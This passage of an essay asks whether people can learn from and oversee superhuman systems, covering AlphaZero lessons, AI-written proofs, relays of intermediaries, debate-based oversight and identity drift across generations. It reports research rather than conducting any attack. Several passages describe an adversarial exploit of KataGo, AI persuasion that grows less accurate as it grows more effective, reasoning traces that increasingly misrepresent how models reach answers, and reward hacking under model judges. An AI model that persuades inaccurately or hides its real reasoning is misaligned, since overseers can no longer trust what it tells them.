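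3. **Filtering for novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector out of patterns found in grandmasters' games, and then out of patterns found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately, which removed another 27.1%.
4. **Teaching people.** Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, solved a set of puzzles. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's own continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

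In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank the grandmasters by name (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave), but the scores are anonymous.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

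One of the puzzles illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance left Black's king slightly exposed, which several moves later made it sound for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, with no immediate gain in return. Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining them in this way was new to the grandmaster, who solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

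All four improved on puzzles they had not seen, as the third achievement requires. But a gain of two puzzles out of twelve could easily be luck, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation, so the average is less certain than they report. They call the study a proof of concept.

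No grandmaster studied an equal number of AlphaZero's positions chosen at random, although the researchers had made that comparison for the machine student. The lessons may therefore have simply encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but think players this experienced are less likely to be influenced in this way. They also note that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another one, so the scores may understate what the players had learned.

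The selection matters more for the question of horizons. Fewer than two in a hundred candidate concepts passed both filters, one of which removed concepts that a student failed to learn. The study is therefore evidence that the best human players can learn some of a superhuman player's ideas, but it can't show what share they can learn. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's continuations but could not try their own moves against it and see how it replied. Schut and colleagues suggest this for a later study.

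Some superhuman play may contain no idea to pass on. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of Rubik's cube. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. People break problems into subgoals, such as finishing one side, because their brains have limited computing power. A machine with enough power can plan to the end, and Griffiths thinks this is why Go experts have found some machine moves alien. The experts were looking for subgoals that the moves may not have had.

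### What Go players learned

The history of Go since 2016 involves far more people than the AlphaZero study. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how good each move was. Players made markedly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and these were better than earlier new moves.

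Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 professional moves from the years around the release of such a program. Afterwards, players made fewer and smaller mistakes, and their moves matched the program's more often. The improvement was greatest early in the game, and younger players improved more than older ones.

Neither study can fully distinguish players who learned the program's ideas from players who memorised its moves. Early positions recur from game to game, so a player can memorise the program's recommendations at home and repeat them at the board. Even a move new to the historical record may come from a program the player consulted beforehand. Players who had grasped the ideas should also improve in the middle of the game, where positions are almost always unfamiliar. The smaller gains there suggest that memory explains part of the effect.

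An attack on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, provides cleaner evidence that a person can learn a new idea from a machine. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. It learned to make KataGo build a ring of stones and then to surround the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late. No human player was known to have used this trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied it and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman KataGo bot. He could not have memorised those games, since the bot was free to vary its moves.

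### Words for ideas that people lack

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody could state the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for them. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. A researcher who finds part of a network that responds to favourable reviews may label it "sentiment" and then assume it matches the human notion in every respect. An unfamiliar label would remind the researcher that the two probably differ.

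On their account, a good new word has to be general enough to be used often, specific enough to be informative, and name something the learner is nearly ready to grasp. Chess players, for example, call a move that attacks two pieces at once a "fork", so they don't have to describe the pattern every time.

As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary and left the rest of the model unchanged. Two of the words conveyed human concepts to the model: a constraint on the length of an answer, and variety among answers. The model responded to both when they appeared in a request. A third word stood for what the model itself treats as a good answer. It conveys a concept from the model to people, who still have to work out what it means from the answers the word produces.

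Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that we don't need new words, because a long description can explain anything a short word can. They accept that this may be true but reply that nobody could talk easily about houses, or invent "houseboat", if they had to describe a house each time. That reply is about convenience, so if the objection is right, new vocabulary would make communication faster without extending what people could in principle understand. Hewitt and colleagues also say that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. The test for a new word is therefore the one Schut and colleagues used, which is whether people who have learned it can recognise and use the concept in new cases.

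### Proofs that people can check but not follow

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third.

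The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in research mathematics. They were more concerned that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems. A computer can verify a proof of the wrong theorem, so a person has to understand the statement even if nobody follows the proof.

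A related problem affected OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians who studied the paper to learn why the code worked would have been reading an explanation of a different proof.

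By late November, the recent announcements ranged from results that outsiders could not even check to results that a computer had checked in full:

- **Told but not able to check.** OpenAI said in October that its model had proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examined it.
- **Checked but not read.** On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" the next day. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), an essay by a mathematician,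 puts the length at roughly 250,000 pages. Someone who read 20 pages a day would finish in about 34 years.
- **Used but perhaps not understood.** The October release included a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim found that it removed technical difficulties from his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report. But he did not know whether anybody understood the proof.

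Kim's case shows that using a result on new problems is different from using the idea behind it. He can use the theorem in his own arguments without knowing what made the proof work, as an engineer can use a formula from a handbook. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) predicts that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" if and when they understood the clever ideas in the papers. It was still unclear at the end of November whether anyone had used such an idea from the manuscripts to solve a different problem.

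Part of the trouble may be bad writing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that such a proof may have an equivalent but more readable version. He proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by its length when the reader can use a shared library of definitions. For example, a 40-line pattern that occurs 100 times takes 4,000 lines to write out in full, but 140 if the author defines it once and then refers to it by name in one line each time.

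Letovsky, an AI researcher, offers this as a guess about mathematics. It fits what Hewitt and colleagues say about words, since a definition is a new word for a pattern that people would otherwise have to spell out. It also has the same limitation, because the reader must learn the definitions first. Shortening may not be enough either, since the Riemann proof would still have 17,000 lines if someone made it a thousand times shorter.

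If no single person can grasp a proof, that doesn't by itself show that its author differs in kind from its readers. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine writes that no human had fully understood it when a startup translated it into Lean in 2026. But people wrote each part, and presumably understood what they were writing. A machine's proof may contain parts that no person has ever understood.

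Mathematicians also had little chance to question the model that wrote the October manuscripts. It was unreleased, and OpenAI published summaries of its reasoning for only ten families of results. Publicly available models can raise useful objections. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong with it, and then reading the argument critically himself. He does not treat their agreement as conclusive. The practice works only as long as he can judge whether an objection is good.

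### How failures show

An explanation can be simplified until it is no longer true. Yampolskiy argues that a complete account of an advanced AI's decision is as complicated as the system that made it, so any account people can follow leaves something out. He imagines a program that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant and explains itself by naming the one or two that counted most.

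For example, suppose the two largest factors count 5 and 3 points in the applicant's favour, and each of the other 98 counts a tenth of a point against. The total is 8 − 9.8 = −1.8, so the program refuses the loan, even though the two factors it would name are both reasons to approve it. An applicant can expose the fault by asking what the program would decide if one detail were different and comparing the answer with what the explanation implies.

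Yampolskiy defines an explainable decision as one with an account that is comprehensible and 100% accurate. He argues that some decisions have no such account because no method can shorten every sequence of symbols without losing information. But this doesn't show that the decisions people care about are among those that can't be shortened. Human explanations rarely meet his standard either. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking caused their cancer leaves out nearly everything that happened in the cells, but the explanation still supports correct predictions about who else is at risk. Yampolskiy's argument rules out perfect explanations, but the communication test needs only explanations that stay true for the cases people will apply them to.

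Developers also report that the reasoning text their models write before answering is becoming a less reliable guide to how the models reach their answers.

Learners can also be confident without having learned anything they can use alone. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students who had no chatbot. In a later exam without chatbots, they scored 17% lower than that group. They did not think they had learned less, so asking them how much they had understood would have missed the problem. A second chatbot, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided the harm.

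Persuasion is the most deceptive way for communication to fail, because the listener's agreement looks like success. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

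A being this persuasive can make people feel they have followed its reasoning even when they haven't. One test is to have it argue for both true and false conclusions without telling listeners which are which. If they accept both equally often, their agreement is no evidence that they understood the arguments for the true ones. A listener may also withdraw an objection because the answer was good or because the speaker was charming. The listener can tell which only by applying the answer to a case the speaker did not choose.

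## Keeping contact through intermediaries

A listener who can't apply a superhuman speaker's answer to new cases may still learn from an intermediary. Few patients could follow an immunology paper, but many can follow their doctor, who has talked to a specialist who has read it. If every neighbouring pair in a series can explain themselves to each other, the two ends are in contact even though they could never hold a conversation. They might pass the communication test together, provided enough of the meaning is preserved from one end to the other.

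### Egan's bridgers

Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Diaspora* (1997) describes a society built on this idea. By the year 2975, many people have altered their own genes and brains. Some can reason about ecology or genetics as easily as we think about a rock, while the "dream apes" have given up language. In a passage quoted in Sharpen Your Axe's *culture war bridgers*, the character Liana explains that groups now sort the world into different categories and care about different things. Some can barely understand each other even with the help of software.

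Liana belongs to a colony of "bridgers" who are trying to fill the gaps. Starting from ordinary human brains, they make small changes in every generation. They vary the direction of the changes, so their children differ from one another as well as from their parents, and the colony stays spread across the whole range of each trait. Each bridger can talk easily to a circle of people, and every circle overlaps with others. Two bridgers may barely understand each other, but a chain of at most four living relatives can always connect them. Setting up a chain to the most distant outsiders takes longer.

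The plan assumes that workable minds can exist at every stage between the two extremes, and that enough of them are alive at the same time. The second assumption fails for humans and chimpanzees, who are linked by an unbroken series of ancestors who are all dead.

Keeping the middle populated may also take very many people. Suppose people differ in a single trait and each can talk to anyone within a fifth of the trait's range. Six evenly spaced people are enough to connect the extremes, with the middle four as intermediaries. If people differ in ten unrelated traits, and the colony wants someone at every combination of the six positions, it needs 6¹⁰ people, or about 60 million. Two particular strangers would still need only four intermediaries, but the right four would have to exist already. Later in the novel, a former bridger who now lives as software gets around this by making a series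 of slightly different copies of himself until the last one can exchange messages with an alien.

A chain of intermediaries can't give its last listener an ability he lacks. Good translators can help when two groups merely use different categories. But if the listener can't follow abstract explanations at all, the nearest intermediary can only tell him what to do or what to expect.

Contact doesn't guarantee trust either. According to Egan's synopsis, two visitors return to the colony to warn that radiation from colliding stars is about to hit the Earth, and they "meet suspicion and disbelief". Their evidence is gravitational waves recorded on the Moon, which presumably few of the people in danger could check. People may also distrust intermediaries for standing between two sides. Sharpen Your Axe gives the example of the Catalan Socialists, whom supporters of independence see as traitors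 and opponents of independence see as sellouts.

### Institutions that know more than their members

People already use chains of this kind to manage more knowledge than any one of them could hold. According to Griffiths, they do this because human brains, unlike computers, cannot copy their contents directly into one another. People have to teach and write instead, and they divide up work so that each specialist can learn from more experience in one field. He thinks the same principles explain corporations and scientific journals.

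During the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan went further in *Singularity: been there, done that* (Sullivan, 1998). He had already heard people say that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he concluded that we can already produce superintelligences, in the form of firms and markets. A chief executive has an ordinary human consciousness but makes decisions based on "superhuman levels of prior processing" by other people. Sullivan pointed out that these larger minds can also form and dissolve. Companies came together to send people to the Moon, then turned to other purposes when the programme proved too expensive. He thought that, as far as superhuman achievements were concerned, the Singularity had already happened.

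In his own comment that year, Hanson wrote that individuals may have limits on the complexity they can handle but that humanity as a whole does not, since groups already understand things that no member does.

These examples show that a group's limit is higher than a person's, but they don't show that a group has no limit. Ten people form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500, so most pairs of people in a large organisation never talk. Instead, managers pass summaries upwards. If each manager hears from ten people, three layers are enough for a thousand workers, but every summary leaves something out. Sullivan himself noted that a corporation with a smart chief executive can still do stupid things when that executive gets wrong data.

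A more basic objection is that a group can be competent at something no one person understands. Passengers on a 747 benefit from what Boeing knows without learning any of it, and the engineer who designed the landing gear may know little about the wings. If a research institute could keep up with a superintelligence while each member followed only a fragment, it would be misleading to say that humans understood the superintelligence.

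One reply is that the institute itself understands. *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* (Matthews, 2023) describes a proposal that a system is more cognitive the more it meets of four conditions: adaptability, information processing, intentionality (having thoughts or goals that are about something) and consciousness. A large firm adapts and processes information. It is debatable whether it has goals beyond those of its employees, and few people think it is conscious.

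A firm can pass the communication test without being a mind, as long as its members can put questions to the neighbours who know the answers. Aircraft makers can usually manage this because each part has an engineer who understands it and knows whom to ask about the parts next to it. If a machine designed one of the parts and nobody can question the machine, contact is lost at that part, even if the aircraft flies well.

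### Dividing a question and staging a debate

AI researchers have developed machine versions of these arrangements to help people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. One method splits a hard task into parts that a person can judge. In an early example from 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise short sections of a book and then summarise the summaries, so that a person could check each step without reading the whole book.

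More recently, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this on much more varied questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. It passed the smaller questions on which its confidence was below 80% to people, then combined all the answers. The researchers used this method on 191 questions for which the model's original answers had been among its least confident.

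The method raised accuracy over that of people working alone by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on factual questions that needed a web search, but made no difference on three sets of questions about deception. The sets averaged only about 15 test questions each, so these figures are rough. Xu and colleagues suspect that the method failed on deception because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation instead of whether the AI in it was deceiving someone. Whoever divides a question is also an intermediary, because people can judge every part correctly and still get the wrong answer if the division left out what mattered.

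Debate is the other main method. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable systems should argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Each system has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that human judges answered 88% of questions about a story correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. But only the debaters had read the story, so part of the benefit came from the passages they quoted. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no information the judges lacked, debate had no consistent advantage over letting judges answer directly.

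In the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge pairs of statements about little-known science and technology, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, a single copy argued for one statement and the judge could ask it questions. They also tested weaker AI models as judges.

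| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The people who heard a debate started below that, partly because the researchers had deliberately included many who held a false belief about the general topic. They improved by 16 points but were still wrong in about two cases out of five. The comparison with a single adviser is less secure. The single-adviser group started ten points higher, and the final difference of nine points between groups of roughly 90 and 80 people could be due to chance, as could the fall for Claude Sonnet 4.

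*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) helps explain why AI judges vary so much. In the study, one model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, the judges tended to rely on its word and did far less checking of their own. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

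They also found that letting the two sides reply to each other gave no benefit beyond the critic's first statement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models that learn from another model's verdicts, found that an extra reply did help when the judge was weak. Training with that reply under the weaker judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training without it under a stronger judge.

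### A relay of ten links

Debate and decomposition try to bridge a gap in one step. A larger gap would need a chain of intermediaries, each depending on the one before, so small losses would compound. If each link preserves a fraction *p* of the important points that reach it, a chain of *n* links preserves *p*ⁿ of them. Egan's four intermediaries make five links, which preserve *p*⁵, while nine intermediaries make ten links, which preserve *p*¹⁰.

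| Each link preserves | After 5 links | After 10 links | After 10, with a check halfway | After 10, with checks halfway and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 93% | 96% |

The second and third columns assume that losses are independent, so a point that has survived one link is no more likely than any other to survive the next. Real losses may follow a pattern. If a message with 100 points passes through ten links that each fail to carry ten of them, 90 points arrive when every link drops the same ten, and none arrive when each link drops a different ten. With independent losses, 35 arrive on average. Losing only ten points could still be a disaster if those ten are the warnings.

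The last two columns show what happens when the original speaker checks listeners further down the chain, assuming each check finds and restores half of the points missing at that stage. In the 90% case, 59% of the message reaches the fifth listener. The check restores half of the missing 41%, which brings the total to just under 80%, and the remaining five links reduce this to 47%. A second check with the last listener restores half of what is still missing.

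A speaker and a distant listener can check for losses in an idea passed between them even if they can't explain themselves to each other. The listener can try the idea on some new cases, and the speaker can mark the answers and send back corrections. This is much easier than conveying the idea, but it finds only the losses that the chosen cases reveal.

### Signs that a relay is failing

One warning sign is that nobody can trace a claim back to its origin. Anyone can test for this by picking a claim that has reached the end of the chain and asking each intermediary where it came from and how they checked it. If they all answer only that they heard it from the previous one, a mistake introduced halfway along will look just like part of the original message.

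Another sign is that the intermediaries share a source of error, such as the same training or textbook. If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence. Carro and colleagues found something similar in panels of seven AI judges that discussed a debate they had read. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels that mixed different models and personas, but fell from 51% to 48% when all seven judges were the same model, although that drop could be chance. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority were about twice as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a wrong one.

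Having people check machines doesn't fully solve this problem. Xu and colleagues found that people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and that the AI's stated confidence poorly predicted which ones.

A relay is also failing if messages travel only downwards. The stronger side may send clear instructions and simplified reasons for years, and the weaker side may follow them without trouble, while no question or complaint gets past the first intermediary. The stronger side then cannot learn from the weaker side that it has been misunderstood, or that it has misunderstood what the weaker side wants. One way to test whether messages also travel upwards is to send a specific objection up the chain and see whether the reply addresses it.

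## Judging a long series of steps

The members of a relay are alive at the same time, so anyone who doubts a message can question the person who passed it on. In a series of successors, the early members are usually dead before the late ones exist. Suppose the enhanced descendant's children edit a few more genes in their own children, and the family continues this for fifty generations. Each generation sees the next as slightly quicker or calmer, but plainly their own kind. Someone alive today who met the fiftieth generation might not recognise them as human.

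### Heaps and salamanders

Philosophers call the puzzle behind this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Theron Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, explains it with sand. Ten billion grains make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Anyone who applies the second claim often enough has to conclude that a single grain is a heap. Applied to successors, the argument goes like this:

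1. People alive today are human.
2. If the members of one stage are human, so are the members of the next, because the difference between them is slight.
3. Every later stage is therefore human, however long the series.

Pummer calls the first claim an "initiation premise" and the second a "tolerance premise". Most philosophers who discuss heaps reject the tolerance premise. Some think there is a particular grain whose removal ends the heap, although nobody can know which. Others think there is a middle range in which neither "heap" nor "not a heap" is correct. On either view, the fact that no step was large doesn't show that the fiftieth generation is human. Someone could also run the argument in reverse, starting with a being that is clearly not human and concluding, by equally small steps, that we aren't human either.

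"Ring species" show a similar pattern without any paradox. The Ensatina salamanders that Oderberg cites live in the mountains around California's Central Valley, and neighbouring populations on each side of the valley interbreed. The two arms of the ring meet again in the south, where one form is plain and the other blotched, and the two seldom interbreed. Genetic studies suggest that some of the populations spent long periods apart, so the ring is less continuous than textbooks used to imply. It still shows that population A can interbreed with B, and B with C, even though A and C seldom interbreed.

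Every generation could recognise its children as its own kind, and we could still fail to recognise the fiftieth generation as ours. An unbroken chain of recognition therefore doesn't show that the people at both ends are the same kind of being.

### Parfit's spectrum

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked how much a person could change and still survive. He imagined surgeons replacing some of his cells with different ones. After a small operation, he wakes up enjoying acting, with a few apparent memories from the life of the film star Greta Garbo. Larger operations replace more of his body and mind. In the last case, scientists destroy him and build a replica of Garbo from new matter. Parfit called this range of cases the Combined Spectrum. It runs from a person who is plainly Parfit to one who plainly isn't.

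Parfit could not believe that a few extra cells would make the difference between life and death, particularly if nobody could find out which ones. He concluded that in the middle of the spectrum the question "Would that person be me?" is empty, meaning that someone who knows which cells and memories remain already knows everything. Pomona College's *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), a student handout, compares these cases to shades between red and orange, where the only facts are the proportions of red and yellow.

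The handout also gives an objection based on the work of Bernard Williams. Suppose the patient wakes up in a white room. If there is no fact about whether that patient is me, there is no fact about whether I see the white room, yet it seems that I must either see it or not. This is a serious objection to Parfit's view of persons, but a much weaker one to the same view of the word "human", because nobody's experience depends on whether a remote descendant counts as human. Parfit's answer may therefore suit the question of whether our descendants are human better than the question of personal identity.

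Parfit noted that some patient along the spectrum would be the first to deny being him, and he saw no reason to trust that patient's belief. The first generation to stop calling itself human would be no more reliable. Parfit also accepted that people could draw a line through the middle cases for tidiness. But the line would be arbitrary, so it would be irrational to regard the case just before it as ordinary survival and the case just after it as death.

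People who favour enhancement usually claim that each step is an improvement, which is stronger than claiming that it makes no difference. Parfit relied on this distinction when critics compared another of his arguments to the sorites. If B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A. That inference doesn't depend on a vague word like "heap". Pummer replies that the distinction is not enough to separate the two kinds of argument, because Parfit's can be rewritten with a tolerance premise.

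Even if each stage in a series is judged better than the one before, we can infer that the last is better than the first only if every comparison uses the same standard. If the people at stage one prefer stage two by their standards, and the people at stage two prefer stage three by theirs, the people at stage one might still find stage three horrible.

### The neighbour test and the anchored test

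There are two obvious ways to judge a series of steps. The neighbour test compares each stage with the one just before it, and the anchored test compares every stage with a fixed starting point, such as people alive today.

A simple model starts with 100 traits that people now value, such as keeping promises, enjoying music and grieving for the dead. At each step, new traits replace a randomly chosen 5% of those present, and lost traits never return. After *n* steps, the average number of original traits left is 100 × 0.95ⁿ, the same formula as for losses in a relay.

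| Steps taken | Traits shared with the previous stage | Original traits left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 95 | 77 |
| 10 | 95 | 60 |
| 14 | 95 | 49 |
| 45 | 95 | 10 |
| 90 | 95 | 1 |

A neighbour test that requires 90 shared traits passes all 90 steps, although almost nothing of the first stage survives. It can also fail a step that should pass, such as a single reform in which a society gives up ten cruel customs and one harmless one. Yet it would pass a society that slid into cruelty five traits at a time.

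An anchored test that requires 50 original traits would stop the series at the fourteenth step, which is 350 years if each step takes 25. The same test could have been anchored 350 years ago, in 1676, to the traits an English magistrate valued. The law then still allowed the burning of heretics, and he might have listed deference to rank, the obedience of wives and zeal against false religion. Religious toleration and votes for women would count as losses by his list, because the test measures only departures from the original traits, not whether those traits were good.

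In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" that can be used to detect some of this bias. Under the test, someone who thinks it would be bad for people to have better memories also considers whether worse memories would be bad. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad should explain why the present amount happens to be best. The test works only for traits that come in amounts, so it doesn't help in deciding whether to replace grief with an emotion that nobody has yet felt.

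A compromise would be to compare each stage with the one ten steps earlier, which people might still know from good records. At this rate of change they would always find about 60 traits in common, and the series could continue forever. Any test whose point of comparison moves with the series has this weakness. A stricter threshold slows the permitted change but doesn't limit the total.

### Who judges, and when

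Each step also changes whoever is judging. Chislenko's *Drifting Identities* (1992) describes a person as a point moving through a space of possible states. It defines an "evaluator" as a function that assigns an identity to each state, usually the same identity across a whole region of states. Chislenko thought there was no objective identity, only the regions that different evaluators draw. The evaluators he cared about most were the people he might become without losing his identity as he currently understood it.

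Chislenko expected that if he changed by expanding, the border of his region would keep moving away from him, so from his own point of view he would never cross it. Lorrey later applied this idea to the Singularity, but Chislenko saw a difficulty in it. One path might lead to a state he now finds the most disgusting imaginable, yet if he took it without looking too far ahead, he would be happy at every point, including the last. Another might lead to a state he now respects, but by the time he arrives he may have changed enough to find it disgusting. He called this "not an easy choice" and did not settle it.

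People judging a change beforehand know what they stand to lose but may be unable to appreciate what they would gain, while those looking back know what they gained but may have been changed so that they can't miss what they lost. Neither is an ideal judge. John Stuart Mill proposed in the nineteenth century that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. A later being who remembers living alone but can no longer enjoy solitude is not fully qualified to judge between solitude and what replaced it.

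Another approach is to ask what the present judges would think if they were wiser. In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who cares about what Fred wants should give him box B. Most people would accept this because Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside the boxes.

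Larger improvements are harder to check. Yudkowsky used "distance" for how difficult it would be to explain the improved self's wishes to the present self, and he allowed that at a long distance the present self would find them incomprehensible. The improved self is then also the result of a long series of steps, even if they take place only in a calculation, so it may be as strange to us as the fiftieth generation it approves of.

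In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise a person and that they may lead to different values. For example, a man who reads philosophy and then fights in a war may reach different conclusions than if he had fought first. If nothing about him makes one order correct, he has to choose between them using the values he already has. Yudkowsky proposed dealing with such disagreements by acting where people's extrapolated wishes agree. But if someone must first choose how to extrapolate those wishes, the agreement may depend on that choice.

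### Approval that the change itself creates

A process can also make people approve of it. If a pill removed curiosity and made everyone who took it glad they had, every user would sincerely recommend it, but no one could tell from their recommendations whether losing curiosity was good.

How strongly later approval suggests that a change was good depends on how often people would also approve of a bad one. Suppose a change is as likely to be good as bad, and people approve of good changes 95% of the time. If they approve of bad ones 20% of the time, their approval raises the probability that the change was good from 50% to about 83%. If they approve of bad ones 90% of the time, the probability rises only to about 51%.

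Asking for consent beforehand avoids part of the problem. *Identification with Change* (2023) discusses David DeGrazia's view that any core characteristic may be altered, as long as the person considering the change autonomously identifies with it. The pill's users would not meet this condition if nobody had told them what it did. Even someone who had been told might not know what life without curiosity is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and changes what they care about. Before such an experience, people can identify only with the change as they imagine it.

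Changes are easier to judge when they can be reversed. The makers of a pill that removes curiosity and produces gladness could let its effects wear off for a month, then ask users whether they wanted to take it again. They could also give some volunteers a version that removed curiosity without producing gladness. These checks are possible only while people can still go back, and volunteers who do go back may forget what they liked about the change.

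### Speed, division and identity

Vinge compared a change that may break identity to an embryo becoming a child, although he granted, in the message that Hanson forwarded, that one might call the child an enhanced embryo. An embryo passes the neighbour test every day until birth but fails the anchored test, and most people are glad that it fails. However, an embryo has no values or plans of its own, so nobody can ask whether the child is what it wanted. Adults facing enhancement have plans that a later being might abandon.

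The size of a change doesn't determine whether the same thing exists before and after it. Parfit gives the example of a butterfly, which is the same insect that was once an egg and then a caterpillar. But an artist who paints over a self-portrait until it shows his father has destroyed the first painting, even though the two portraits look more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly. Which changes a thing can survive depends on what kind of thing it is, and people disagree about whether they are bodies, minds or something else.

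Speed matters for a different reason. If the fourteen steps in the table take 350 years, each generation has time to live with one change before choosing the next, but everyone who valued the original traits dies early in the series. If all fourteen happen in a year, people who refused to change can still meet those who accepted and object to what they see. But they have little time to object before the next step, and people judging the later steps have hardly any experience to judge by.

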